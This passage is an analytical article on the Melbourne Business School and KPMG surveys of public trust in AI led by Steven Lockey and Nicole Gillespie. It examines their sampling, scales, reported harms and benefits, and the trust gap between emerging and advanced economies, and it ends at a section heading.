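# Steven Lockey's survey findings on perceived AI risks, benefits and cross-country differences

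## The surveys and how they measure trust, risk and benefit

Steven Lockey is a researcher at Melbourne Business School who studies trust in organisations and technology. He and Nicole Gillespie, a professor of management at the same school, have led a series of surveys on how the public sees artificial intelligence, in partnership with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. The series began in Australia in 2020 and had reached 47 countries by January 2025. In the latest survey, 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems, most people expected benefits from AI and also worried about harms, and people in emerging economies were considerably more trusting than people in advanced ones. Interpreting these results requires knowing who answered and how the team turned the answers into percentages.

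### The researchers and their funding

Before turning to AI, Lockey wrote a doctoral thesis on the role of emotions when a company loses its customers' trust and tries to repair it. The thesis, completed at Durham in 2017, used Volkswagen's emissions scandal as its main case, according to the University of Queensland's profile *Dr Steve Lockey*. Lockey joined Queensland in 2019, and the first AI survey followed a year later. Nicole Gillespie held a chair in organisational trust at Queensland before moving to Melbourne as Chair of Trust. Her new role includes leading a research programme with KPMG Australia, according to the University of Melbourne's announcement *Meet our new Chair of Trust, Nicole Gillespie*. Gillespie and Lockey jointly led the design, data collection, analysis and reporting of the latest survey, according to Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), *Trust, attitudes and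 use of artificial intelligence* (the 2025 report from here on). The report's other authors are Tabi Ward, Alexandria Macdade and Gerard Hassed.

KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne paid for the work. Gillespie and colleagues state that the university team conducted and reported it independently. They also took advice at several stages from an eighteen-member advisory group. At least five of its members appear as KPMG staff or advisers in the 2025 or 2020 report.

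KPMG also has a commercial interest in the findings. In the University of Melbourne's press release for the survey, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, KPMG's global head of AI, David Rowlands, linked them to the firm's "Trusted AI" work for clients. None of this suggests that anyone manipulated the results. But the finding that four in five people would be more willing to trust AI if organisations had assurance mechanisms, such as independent checks, suits an auditing firm very well. It deserves a closer reading than the findings on trust and harm, where it is hard to see which answer KPMG would prefer.

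### Four surveys in five years

The first survey covered 2,575 Australians between 24 June and 21 July 2020. Lockey is the first author of its report, Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis (2020), *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. The team extended the work to five countries in 2021, and to 17 countries and 17,193 people in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The fourth survey ran from November 2024 to mid-January 2025 and had 48,340 respondents in 47 countries. As of June 2026, the project page of Gillespie and colleagues listed no later wave. A book chapter by the project's two leaders, Lockey and Gillespie (2025), *Trust in AI*, uses the 2022 data.

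The questions changed between surveys. In 2020 the team asked about AI in healthcare, policing, human resources and financial investment. By the fourth survey they had dropped policing and investment and added generative AI. The measure of acceptance also changed. In 2020 Lockey and colleagues sorted Australians into those who tolerate AI (28%), accept it (42%), approve of it (16%) or embrace it (7%), while the later survey uses a five-step scale from "not at all" to "completely". Because of these changes, the surveys do not give a continuous trend from 2020 to 2025. The 2025 report compares only the last two surveys, and only on questions that stayed the same or nearly the same.

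### Who answered in 2025

The company Dynata supplied samples of 1,001 to 1,098 adults per country from online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys. The team matched each sample to official statistics on age, gender and region, and in most countries the match was within five percentage points.

The main difficulty was recruiting older people, and in eight countries the panels did not yield enough respondents over 65. In Slovenia, over-65s made up 11% of the sample when they should have made up 27%, a larger gap than the slight under-representation Gillespie and colleagues describe on the project page. Respondents in China, Egypt and Nigeria were more urban than the general population, and samples from emerging economies tended to contain too many graduates, which matters for any comparison between richer and poorer countries.

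Every country has about a thousand respondents, so Estonia counts as much as India in the global averages. The published figures fit this: 39% of people in the 30 advanced economies and 57% in the 17 emerging ones are willing to trust AI, and weighting those figures by the number of countries gives 45.5%, close to the reported 46%. The 46% is therefore an average across the surveyed countries rather than across the world's population. The averages also depend on which countries the team chose. It wanted every world region in the survey, but within regions it favoured countries at or near the top of an index of governments' readiness for AI. The only African countries surveyed were Nigeria, Egypt and South Africa.

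### What respondents went through

Translators put the English questionnaire into each country's main language or languages, and separate translators turned it back into English to catch shifts in meaning. Respondents could also choose English. They gave their demographic details and answered questions about their own understanding of AI before they read a definition of it. The definition, which the team adapted from one by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), described AI as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

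Next came the step that matters most for reading the results. The team randomly assigned each person to one of four AI applications, and that person's answers on trust, acceptance, risks and benefits concern that application:

- generative AI, which creates text, images, audio or video from a user's prompts
- healthcare AI, which helps doctors decide on diagnosis and treatment
- human resources AI, which helps managers decide on hiring and promotion
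- AI systems in general

A country's figure for "trust in AI" therefore combines answers about four applications. Globally, 52% of people are willing to trust healthcare AI, 45% AI in general, 44% generative AI and 42% human resources AI, which again averages to 46%. A different choice of applications would have produced a different overall figure. Only about 250 people in each country answered about any one application, so even with perfect random sampling, each application's national percentage would have a margin of error of roughly six points either way, compared with three for the full sample of 1,000.

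Respondents read a short description of the AI application they were asked about before answering. The healthcare description says the system is "used to improve the diagnosis of disease" and explains that it compares a patient's data with large datasets, but does not mention errors. This is a reasonable way to make sure that everyone has the same thing in mind, but people who have never knowingly encountered such a system are partly responding to a fairly favorable description.

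Respondents then answered questions about regulation, followed by a block for those in work or education and some open-ended questions. To screen out careless answers, the team removed people who finished implausibly fast and placed attention checks at two points. They excluded anyone who failed both checks, as well as anyone who failed one and also ticked the same box down the page, wrote nonsense in the open-ended questions or gave contradictory answers.

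The team drew its lists of harms and benefits from earlier pilot tests, in which it analysed what people wrote in their own words. It ran both large pilots in rich English-speaking countries, one with 751 people in Britain, the United States and Australia and the other with 793 in the United States and Britain. The list of harms could therefore easily be missing some that worry people in Lagos or Cairo but seldom occur to anyone in Sydney.

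### Trust, trustworthiness and acceptance

The team defines trust, as is common in the research literature, as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to an AI system because one expects it to work well. In practice, that means being willing to rely on its output or to share information with it. The team measures both with seven questions, along with a direct question about trusting AI systems. Willingness to do each can differ. For healthcare AI, 57% are willing to share their information but only 48% are willing to rely on the output.

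Perceived trustworthiness is how far a person believes that AI is capable (accurate, reliable and helpful) and safe and ethical to use, measured with nine questions. A person can believe a system is trustworthy and still decline to rely on it. Gillespie and colleagues say this is why trustworthiness usually scores higher than trust, although the two are strongly correlated (.79). Acceptance is how far a person accepts or approves of the use of AI.

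Respondents answer on five- or seven-point scales, and the team reports most answers as the percentage of people who chose a certain point or higher.

| Measure | What respondents answer | Steps | Answers that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | How willing they are to "rely on information or content provided by an AI system" | 7 | "Somewhat willing" and above |
| Perceived trustworthiness | Whether most AI applications "are safe and secure to use" | 7 | "Somewhat agree" and above |
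| Acceptance | How far they "accept/approve the use of" the application | 5 | "Moderately" and above |
| Expected benefit | How far they expect a listed benefit, such as improved efficiency | 5 | "To a moderate extent" and above |
| Perceived risk | How concerned they are about a listed harm, such as loss of privacy | 5 | "To a moderate extent" and above |

The team also asked whether people had encountered or observed each harm and benefit themselves, but only if they had experience of their assigned application.

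The percentages include the middle answer on the five-step scales but not on the seven-step scales, as the last column of the table shows. This difference explains part of the contrast in the 2025 report between low trust (46%) and wide acceptance (72%). Of all respondents, 28% have low acceptance, 39% moderate and 33% high. The 72% figure combines the moderate and high groups. Counting only the high group would give 33%, which is lower than the share willing to trust AI. There is a fair case for including the middle answer on one scale and not the other, because someone who accepts AI "moderately" does accept it to a degree, whereas someone "neither willing nor unwilling" to trust it leans neither way. The report also describes most people's acceptance as low or moderate, which is equally true of the same three numbers. The middle answer counts for harms as well, so a person who is concerned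 "to a moderate extent" is counted as concerned.

### Two headlines that went wrong

Of the respondents, 46% are willing to trust AI, 19% are neutral and 35% are unwilling. Gillespie and colleagues combine the last two groups and describe 54% of people as "wary" about trusting AI, a word loose enough to cover both. The University of Melbourne opened its press release with the less careful claim that more than half of people globally are "unwilling to trust AI", and gave the 46% figure a few lines later. The news site IT-Online repeated the claim, as did Melbourne Business School under the same title.

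It is wrong by nineteen points. Barely a third of respondents are unwilling, and among those who lean one way or the other, the willing outnumber the unwilling by 57% to 43%. The average scores are close to neutral. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is the midpoint, the mean is 4.3 for healthcare AI and between 3.9 and 4.0 for the other three applications.

The second error was in a Cyprus Mail story, which reported that 58% of people viewed AI as untrustworthy, an increase on the previous study. In the 2025 report, 58% is the share who see AI systems as trustworthy, with more faith in their technical ability (65%) than in their safety and ethics (52%). The share who see them as untrustworthy must be below 42%, since the remainder also includes people who neither agreed nor disagreed. The story was right about the direction of change. In the 17 countries with data from both years, the share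 who see AI as trustworthy fell from 63% in 2022 to 56% in 2024.

### When a difference counts as a difference

With 48,340 respondents, almost any gap between two groups is statistically significant. If the sample were split evenly into two groups, a gap of 1.5 percentage points would pass the researchers' strict test of p below .001, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than once in a thousand tries. The researchers therefore report a difference between groups only if its effect size, partial eta-squared, is also at least .03. In a simple comparison of groups, this is the share of the variation in people's answers that is associated with their group. By the usual rule of thumb, .01 is small, .06 is medium and .14 is large.

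For two groups of equal size with opinion split near the middle, the three per cent threshold corresponds to a gap of about 17 percentage points. Two groups reported as no different may therefore still differ by five or ten points.

The team sets a lower bar for changes over time than for differences between countries. To report a change between 2022 and 2024, they require only p below .001, arguing that even a small shift across a whole population can be informative. That is defensible, but a reported change may be much smaller than a reported difference between countries. The fall in perceived trustworthiness from 63% to 56%, for example, corresponds to a drop in the mean from 4.8 to 4.6 on the seven-point scale. The comparison over time also leaves out generative AI, which the team had not asked about in 2022, and it tracks willingness to rely on AI (52% in 2022, 43% in 2024) instead of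 the full trust scale. The 43% for 2024 differs from the 46% in the headlines because the two figures come from different questions, applications and sets of countries.

The team also drew a fresh sample each time, so the data can show that the share of Japanese respondents willing to rely on AI fell from 43% to 21%, but not how many individuals changed their minds, or which ones. The researchers suggest that people grew more cautious because they used AI more and saw its limits. Testing that would require surveying the same people before and after they started using AI.

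## Which harms and benefits people report

The researchers suggest that people have grown more cautious because they have seen AI's limits. If so, the harms people report should give some idea of what those limits are. Gillespie and colleagues asked respondents how concerned they were about thirteen possible harms, and asked those with experience of their assigned application whether they had experienced or observed each one.

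### The thirteen harms

| Harm | Concerned | Experienced or observed | Source of harm, as the authors group them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity risks | 85% | 44% | Malicious use |
| Loss of human interaction and connection | 83% | 55% | Careless or excessive use |
| Misinformation or disinformation | 82% | 52% | Malicious use |
| Deskilling and dependency | 82% | 48% | Careless or excessive use |
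| Loss of privacy or intellectual property | 82% | 41% | Careless or excessive use |
| Manipulation or harmful use | 81% | 40% | Malicious use |
| Job loss | 80% | 42% | None given |
| System failure | 79% | 46% | Malfunction |
| Human rights being undermined | 79% | 34% | None given |
| Inaccurate outcomes | 77% | 54% | Malfunction |
| Disadvantage due to unequal access to AI | 76% | 40% | None given |
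| Environmental impact | 69% | 34% | None given |
| Bias or unfair treatment | 68% | 31% | Malfunction |

Each label covers a range of worries. Cybersecurity risks include hacking and malware, and misinformation includes deepfakes. The researchers' example of loss of human interaction is losing the option to speak to a human service provider, so that label covers both frustration with a bank's chatbot and fear that AI will make people lonelier. The survey combines loss of privacy and loss of intellectual property in one item, so a patient worried about medical records and an illustrator worried about copied drawings would give the same answer.

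Concern varies little between harms. For eleven of the thirteen, between 76% and 85% of respondents are concerned, which suggests that many people are at least moderately concerned about nearly everything on the list. The order near the top therefore means little. The concern is also milder than the percentages might suggest. In the 17 countries that the team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the 2024 average was 3.4 on a scale where 3 means concerned "to a moderate extent" and 4 "to a large extent".

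Experience of harms varies more than concern about them, and the ranking is different. Cybersecurity ranks first for concern but sixth for experience, while inaccurate outcomes rank tenth for concern and second for experience. A hacked bank account does more damage than a wrong answer from a chatbot, so it makes sense to fear it more even if it happens less often. The team did not ask how serious the harms were, so the data cannot show whether people worry about the wrong things.

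Bias comes last on both counts. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people may not know that AI systems can pick up bias from the data used to build them, but they did not test this explanation. Another possible reason is that bias is hard for any one person to see. A job applicant rejected by hiring software, for example, seldom learns how it treated other applicants. Errors can also fall mostly on particular groups. *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues, cites a study in which facial analysis software misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. Such a harm could be severe for the people affected and still produce a low national average.

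Lockey's survey traces the public's concerns to three broad sources: AI malfunctions, malicious or misleading use, and careless or excessive use. Averaged across the three harms listed under each source, concern is 75% for malfunctions, 83% for malicious or misleading use, and 82% for careless or excessive use. Experience of these harms differs less, at 44%, 45% and 48%. Without bias, the malfunction averages would rise to 78% for concern and 50% for experience.

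The examples leave out four of the harms, including job loss, which is hard to classify as either malfunction or misuse. When a company replaces its translators with AI, the system has not malfunctioned, and the company may be using it exactly as the maker intended. More reliable systems and stricter rules against misuse would therefore do little to help the translators.

### What the headline percentages mean

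According to the 2025 report's summary figures, 79% of people are concerned about negative outcomes and 43% have experienced or observed them. Both figures match the average of the thirteen rows in the table. The share of people who named at least one harm must be higher. It is at least 85% for concern, because 85% are concerned about cybersecurity alone, and at least 55% for experience.

The averages also cannot show how many harms any one person has experienced or witnessed. An average of 43% across the thirteen harms implies that respondents reported about 5.6 each on average, but it could arise if everyone reported five or six, or if 43% reported all thirteen and everyone else none. The average therefore does not establish the claim in Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* that 43% of people have experienced or witnessed "many of these negative outcomes".

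A second problem with "two in five people" is that most of the sample never got the question, because they had no experience of their assigned application. The share with experience was 59% for AI in general and 50% for generative AI, but only 21% for human resources AI and 18% for healthcare AI. If the four groups were equal in size, about 37% of the sample answered, or roughly 18,000 people, and the 43% is an average among them. Some of the other 63% may also have experienced harm, since a person assigned healthcare AI might have lost work to generative AI and had no chance to report it here.

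This also makes the table's two columns hard to compare. The concern figures draw equally on all four applications, whereas about three quarters of the people who answered on experience were describing AI in general or generative AI. People in emerging economies, where experience of AI is more common, made up about 45% of those who answered on experience, compared with 36% of the full sample. Inaccurate outcomes may therefore rank higher for experience than for concern partly because the experience column includes more chatbot users.

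### Benefits and how people weigh them

On average across twelve listed benefits of AI, 83% of people expect each one to at least a moderate extent, and 73% of those with experience of their application say they have experienced or observed it.

| Benefit | Expected | Experienced or observed |
|---|---|---|
| Less time on mundane or repetitive tasks | 89% | 81% |
| Improved efficiency | 88% | 82% |
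| Improved accessibility of information or services | 86% | 78% |
| Improved effectiveness | 85% | 78% |
| Seven others | 75–84% | 68–74% |
| Increased fairness | 74% | 54% |

The seven others are greater precision or personalisation, lower costs or better use of resources, innovation, enhancing what people can do, better decisions, better outcomes for people and more creativity. Most of the benefits on the list concern getting things done, and people report these most often. They report greater fairness less often, and how often depends heavily on the application. Between 62% and 64% of people with experience of AI in human resources or healthcare had seen it increase fairness, compared with 41% to 42% for generative AI and AI in general. Fairness is the least commonly reported benefit and unfair treatment is the least commonly reported harm, perhaps because many people can't tell whether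 an AI system is fair.

People with experience of AI reported an average of about 8.7 of the twelve benefits and 5.6 of the thirteen harms. Some of this imbalance is unsurprising, since many of them chose to use AI and presumably keep using it because it helps. The 83% and 79% are harder to compare because one measures what people expect and the other what concerns them, and someone can be very concerned about a harm they think is unlikely.

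In response to a separate question, 42% of people said the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, 32% said the risks outweigh the benefits, and 26% thought they were about even. The 42% includes people who said the benefits only "slightly" outweigh the risks. The balance varies a good deal between countries, mainly because expected benefits vary much more than concern about harms.

The question began "For you personally", so the 42% who answered that the benefits outweigh the risks were not judging whether AI is good for society. Many of the thirteen harms affect society more than the individual user, as Gillespie and colleagues point out. A person could find AI useful at work, fear what deepfakes will do to elections and consistently answer that the benefits outweigh the risks for them.

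### Employees and students

Employed respondents whose organisations use AI also described how it had affected their workplace. Their answers are more concrete about job loss, deskilling and loss of human contact than the general list is.

Among employees, 17% said AI had reduced job security in their workplace, 37% said it had increased it, and 46% saw no effect. In the general question, however, 42% of respondents said they had experienced or observed job loss. Both results can be true because people can observe job loss among friends or at other firms, and the employee sample excludes people who are out of work because of AI. Employees were more pessimistic about the future. While 29% agreed that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates, 48% disagreed, and about two in five expected it to replace jobs in their own area of work.

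The evidence on deskilling is mixed. More than half of employees (55%) said AI had increased the use and development of skills and abilities at work, and only 13% said it had reduced them. Yet 49% said they at least sometimes rely on AI to do a task instead of learning how to do it, and 43% at least sometimes feel unable to finish their work without it. People may well be gaining skill with AI while losing, or never acquiring, the skills it replaces. The survey relies on employees' own judgment of their abilities, and someone who has never learned to do a task without AI would struggle to notice which skills they lack.

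Reports about human contact are similarly split. Among employees, 42% said AI had increased communication or collaboration and 19% said AI had reduced it, although 48% at least sometimes use AI instead of involving other people. Loss of human interaction is the harm people report most often in the general list, so much of it probably happens outside the workplace. That would fit the researchers' example of a service with no human to talk to.

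The benefit people most often expect from AI is less time spent on repetitive tasks, and 81% of those with experience of their application report it. But among employees, slightly more said that AI had increased the time they spent on such tasks (39%) than said it had reduced it (36%). AI may create new repetitive work, such as checking and correcting its output. Some employees may also have misread the scale, since "increased" was the favorable answer for most items on the list, such as efficiency and quality.

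The 2,499 students were less positive about AI's effect on other people and on their own thinking. While 36% said their critical thinking had suffered, 37% said it had improved. Some 32% said they communicated and collaborated less with teachers and fellow students, and 30% said they did so more, a much worse balance than among employees. Three quarters had at least sometimes asked AI a question instead of their teacher or lecturer.

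Students also report more dependence on AI than employees do, though the report makes the gap look larger by counting the two groups differently. Its figure of over three quarters of students who rely on AI instead of learning to do things themselves includes those who do so "rarely", while its figure of half of employees includes only those who do so at least "sometimes". Counting both groups from "sometimes" upwards gives 57% of students and 49% of employees. On the same basis, 53% of students and 43% of employees feel unable to finish work without AI.

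A real gap remains, consistent with earlier research. In their 2021 review, Lockey and colleagues report that over-reliance on AI tends to be a problem among novices, while experts are generally less willing to trust it. Students are almost always novices, and skipping the learning harms them most, because an employee who hands over a familiar task has at least learned how to do it.

### What changed between 2022 and 2024

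In the 17 countries with data from both years, the share of people who feel at least moderately worried about AI rose from 49% to 62%, with increases in 15 countries. Trust fell over the same period, and the share who think the benefits outweigh the risks fell from 50% to 41%, with declines in 15 countries.

As with trustworthiness, the shifts in average scores are smaller than the percentages suggest. Average worry rose from 2.6 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, according to the report's country-by-country table. (Its main text gives 2.4 for 2022, but the country scores average 2.6.) The balance of benefits and risks moved from 4.4 to 4.1 on a seven-point scale. Many people sit near the middle of these scales, so a modest change in attitude can move a lot of them into a different category.

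Between 2022 and 2024, concern about the listed harms rose much less than general worry about AI. The overall average went from 3.3 to 3.4, though concern rose in nine countries, most sharply in the Netherlands (from 67% to 85%) and Germany (from 65% to 79%). Expected benefits did not change in most countries, but people judged the overall balance of benefits and risks less favourably.

Brazil is the clearest case of worry about AI rising while concern about the listed harms barely changed. The share of people who were worried rose from 49% to 75%, and the share who said the benefits outweigh the risks fell from 71% to 44%, but average concern about the listed harms rose only from 3.4 to 3.5. Brazilians may have started to give the same harms more weight, or been worried about something the researchers did not list.

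### What the list leaves out

The 2021 review offers a useful check on the list, because it began from academic research and not from pilot surveys. Lockey and colleagues went through 102 publications on trust in AI and organised them around five challenges:

- the difficulty of seeing or explaining how a system reaches its results
- accuracy and reliability
- automation of human work
- design that makes AI seem human
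- the extraction of large amounts of personal data

Most of the review's five challenges have a counterpart among the survey's thirteen harms. Accuracy corresponds to inaccurate outcomes and bias, automation to deskilling, and data extraction to loss of privacy. The review links human-like design to manipulation and to people overestimating what a system can do. Opacity is missing from the survey's list, so a patient who objects that nobody can explain an AI's diagnosis could report that only through another item, if at all. The survey also covers misinformation, cybersecurity and environmental impact, which are not among the five challenges.

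Neither list includes the possibility that people could lose control of AI systems. The closest of the thirteen harms is system failure, but a system breaking down is a different worry from one that works well and pursues something its operators do not want. The omission is understandable because three quarters of respondents answered about a specific application, such as hiring software, where it would be odd to ask about this kind of loss of control. Still, these surveys cannot show that the public is unconcerned about losing control of AI, or that this concern ranks below job loss or privacy.

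The team asked employees how much say humans and AI should each have in managerial decisions such as hiring, promotion and pay. The most popular choice, at 45%, gave humans 75% of the say and AI 25%. Another 29% preferred an even split, 14% wanted no AI involvement, and only 12% would give AI most or all of the say. Most employees wanted people to stay in charge of these decisions, but the team did not ask whether they expected that to last.

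## The trust gap between emerging and advanced economies

The global averages combine rather different answers from advanced and emerging economies. While analysing the 2025 data, Gillespie and colleagues noticed that the pattern followed the International Monetary Fund's classification of countries into these two groups, and they adopted it for their report. The emerging group includes India and Nigeria, but also Poland, Chile and two wealthy Gulf states, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

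### The gap on each measure

| Measure | Emerging | Advanced | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 57% | 39% | +18 |
| See AI as trustworthy | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| Accept the use of AI | 84% | 65% | +19 |
| Expect benefits | 90% | 79% | +11 |
| Experienced or observed benefits | 82% | 65% | +17 |
| Say benefits outweigh risks | 50% | 38% | +12 |
| Feel optimistic | 82% | 61% | +21 |
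| Feel worried | 56% | 64% | −8 |
| Concerned about harms | 78% | 79% | −1 |
| Experienced or observed harms | 46% | 40% | +6 |

The same 18-point gap in trust appears in a separate question to employees about AI tools for work. In emerging economies, 63% of employees were willing to trust these tools, compared with 45% in advanced economies.

On the five-point scale, country averages for expected benefits are 3.8 in emerging economies and 3.3 in advanced ones, about the same gap as for acceptance (3.4 and 2.9). The gap in benefits looks smaller in percentages, partly because nearly everyone expects at least moderate benefits, which leaves little room for a difference.

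Among people with experience of the AI application they were asked about, the groups differ most on whether AI has increased fairness (66% in emerging economies and 43% in advanced ones). The gaps for greater creativity and better outcomes for people are about 20 points.

### Similar concern, different trust

Concern about the listed harms is almost identical in the two groups of countries, at 78% and 79%, even though people in one group trust AI more.

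Countries with the same average level of concern can differ widely in trust. China and Japan both average 3.1 out of 5 for concern, but China scores 5.0 out of 7 for trust and Japan 3.5. India and Finland both average 3.4 for concern, yet India scores 5.2 for trust and Finland 3.2, the lowest of all 47 countries. Greater fear of the listed harms therefore doesn't explain why Finns are so much less trusting than Indians.

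General worry does differ, as the table shows. In Japan, 70% of people feel worried about AI and 37% feel excited, while in China 43% feel worried and over 80% feel excited. Worry may reflect people's overall feeling about AI, including its benefits, more than how many specific dangers they see.

People in different countries also rank the harms similarly. Either cybersecurity or loss of human connection comes first almost everywhere, and either bias or environmental impact comes last in every country. The exceptions at the top are China, Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, where job loss ranks or ties for first. These are five of the seven most trusting countries in the survey. People can both trust AI and worry about losing their jobs to it, since a system reliable enough to trust is also more likely to be able to do someone's job. But a harm can rank first even where overall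 concern is fairly low, as in China, which has the lowest overall concern of any country, at 67%.

Job loss also stands out in what people report having experienced or observed, at 46% in emerging economies and 34% in advanced ones. Gillespie and colleagues call this difference a trend, and its exact size is uncertain. Slightly under half of respondents were in emerging economies, so the two figures should average about 39%, but the report gives 42% for all countries combined.

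### Six countries supply nearly half the gap

Willingness to trust AI ranges from 79% in Nigeria and 76% in India to 28% in Japan and 25% in Finland. The two economic groups overlap a good deal in the middle of the range, although Melbourne Business School describes a "stark contrast" between them. At least half of people are willing to trust AI in four advanced economies: Norway (54%), Spain, Israel and Singapore. Fewer than half are willing in five emerging economies, including Poland, which at 41% is level with the United States and Denmark.

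The researchers note that six emerging economies show the pattern most strongly: India, China, Nigeria, Egypt, the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The averages they publish for each country make it possible to work out how much of the gap comes from these six:

| Group | Average trust (1–7) | Lead over advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 emerging economies | 4.46 | 0.64 |
| The six named countries | 4.97 | 1.14 |
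| The other 11 emerging economies | 4.19 | 0.36 |
| The 30 advanced economies | 3.83 | – |

Leaving out the six countries reduces the gap from 0.64 to 0.36 of a point, so they account for about 43% of it. The gap in the share of people willing to trust AI shrinks from 18 percentage points to 11, and that share is 50% in the other eleven countries.

Removing the most trusting members of any group lowers its average, so 0.36 is no more accurate than 0.64. The six countries are also too populous to dismiss, since India and China alone have about 2.8 billion people. The calculation is useful because it shows that "emerging economies trust AI more" describes some countries much better than others. It describes Nigeria very well, but much less well Chile and Colombia, whose averages of 4.0 are at the neutral midpoint and below those of Norway, Latvia, Singapore, Spain, Greece, Israel, South Korea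 and Switzerland.

High expectations of AI's benefits are common across emerging economies, while high trust is concentrated in a smaller set of them. Without the six, the average score for expected benefits in emerging economies falls only from 3.82 to 3.79, still well above the 3.31 in advanced economies. Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico all score 3.9, the same as Egypt and higher than China.

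Average concern is nearly equal in emerging and advanced economies, but it differs within the emerging group. It is 3.25 in the six countries and 3.55 in the other eleven, compared with roughly 3.4 in the advanced economies. These differences are small on a five-point scale, but they complicate the researchers' argument that people in emerging economies see the harms much as others do, so their trust is not "blind optimism." Although that similarity holds for the emerging group as a whole, people in the countries with the most trust are somewhat less concerned than average, and higher concern in Latin America and South Africa offsets this.

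Another possible explanation for the gap is that people in some countries tend to choose higher answers on survey scales whatever the question. This could partly explain the results in Colombia, where people gave high scores to both benefits (3.9) and harms (3.8). It fits Nigeria poorly, because this habit should have raised both scores, but Nigerians gave the highest score of any country for benefits (4.1) and one of the lowest for harms (3.2).

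### Who the samples represent

Online panels reach a different part of society in Nigeria than in Germany. Graduates make up 87% of India's sample and 78% of Nigeria's, but only 31% of Germany's. Since graduates everywhere tend to trust AI more, the trust gap could partly reflect the different shares of graduates in the samples.

The samples with high shares of graduates come mainly from the same six countries that account for so much of the gap. Graduates make up 80% of those samples on average, compared with 47% in both the other eleven emerging economies and the advanced economies. A difference in the share of graduates therefore cannot explain why those eleven countries are more trusting than the advanced ones. Some of the eleven samples may still have a higher share of graduates than their countries' populations.

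To test the objection, Gillespie and colleagues compared the countries and economic groups again, adjusting statistically for differences in age and education. The pattern did not change, and the reported differences remained significant and large enough to count as meaningful by their own standard.

A rough calculation suggests that the high share of graduates in the six countries' samples explains only part of the trust gap. Across all countries, 52% of graduates and 39% of other people are willing to trust AI, a difference of 13 points. If that difference held within each of the six countries, removing every graduate from their samples would lower average trust from 70% to about 60%. This is still far above the 39% average in advanced economies, which includes their graduates. In South Korea, 73% of the sample are graduates, but only 44% of the whole sample are willing to trust AI.

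The researchers did not publish the adjusted figures, however, so the gap may have narrowed without disappearing. The check they describe also leaves out income and urban residence. Income has a much stronger link with trust than education does. Among people who place their household in a high income group, 69% are willing to trust AI, compared with 45% of those in the middle and 32% of those in a low one. The researchers say that people who answer online surveys in emerging economies are commonly more affluent and more urban than the general population. Their table of sample characteristics does not give incomes by country, so we cannot estimate how much this affects the gap.

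Statistical adjustment cannot make up for missing people who had no chance to answer. India's sample contains only about 130 non-graduates, all of whom had joined an online panel. They may have more in common with the graduates on that panel than with a farm worker who rarely uses the internet. The survey gives good evidence that educated internet users in India and Nigeria trust AI far more than the public in Finland or Japan does, but much weaker evidence about India and Nigeria as a whole.

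Younger people trust AI more, and the average respondent was 38 in Nigeria and 53 in Japan. Nigeria's population is much younger than Japan's, so the part of the trust gap that comes from age is a real difference between the two publics. Adjusting for age helps to explain the gap but does not correct an error in it.

### The same gap in 2022

The team's previous survey offers a limited test of whether the gap lasts. Of the 17 countries it covered in late 2022, four were emerging economies: Brazil, India, China and South Africa. People in these four were the most willing to rely on AI in both 2022 and 2024.

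Willingness to rely on AI fell between the two surveys, from 52% to 43% across all 17 countries, with declines in 12 of them. Gillespie and colleagues say in a note that they found no clear difference between emerging and advanced economies in how attitudes changed. Their country averages fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 5.1 to 4.8 on the seven-point scale in the four emerging economies and from 4.0 to 3.7 in the thirteen advanced ones. The gap was just over one point in both years. It is wider than the 0.64-point gap across all 47 countries because two of the four emerging economies are India and China, and because this comparison uses only the questions about reliance.

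The changes differed across the four countries. In Brazil, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 67% to 53%, leaving the country's average score (4.4) only just above Singapore's (4.3). South Africa's average score hardly changed, from 4.7 to 4.6, although the share of South Africans who see AI as trustworthy fell from 76% to 62%.

Worry may be an exception to the common trend. In 2022 the two groups were equally worried, with averages of 2.6 on a five-point scale. By 2024 the average had risen to 3.0 in the advanced economies and 2.8 in the emerging ones. China was the only one of the 17 countries where worry fell, and without it the emerging economies would also have averaged 3.0. With so few countries, the 2024 gap could easily be due to China alone.

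### What other surveys find

The market research company Ipsos runs a yearly survey on AI that gives an independent comparison. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that people in Asia and Latin America are, on average, more likely than people elsewhere to think that AI has more benefits than drawbacks and to be excited about products that use it. The previous year's edition, Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, covered 30 countries and found that excitement (52%) and nervousness (53%) were almost equally common overall, and that excitement seemed to correlate with people's economic outlook.

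These results match the Melbourne survey's finding that people in emerging economies expect a lot from AI, which is where those economies are most alike. They are a weaker test of the trust gap, because being excited about a product is different from being willing to rely on its output. Latin Americans in the Melbourne survey, for example, had high expectations but only middling trust. Asia is also a broad category that includes both Japan, near the bottom of the Melbourne ranking for trust, and India, near the top. And if Ipsos reaches the same educated and connected people in emerging economies, the two surveys could match and still be wrong about the wider public.

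The surveys differ more on how opinion is changing. The Melbourne team found that fewer people in 2024 than in 2022 said the benefits of AI outweigh the risks. Yet *Public Opinion*, a chapter in the yearly AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that the share who see more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on the Ipsos data, also reports increases in many of the 30 countries between 2022 and 2025.

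Timing could account for some of this, since the Melbourne survey would not have captured any improvement after January 2025. The questions also differed. Melbourne respondents weighed up what one AI application meant for them personally, while Ipsos asked whether people agreed with a statement about products and services that use AI. Someone might well think AI products are useful overall but have become less sure about a system that helps decide who gets hired. The evidence is therefore stronger for the difference between countries than for whether opinion is improving or worsening.

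## How the authors explain the gap, and how well their data support it

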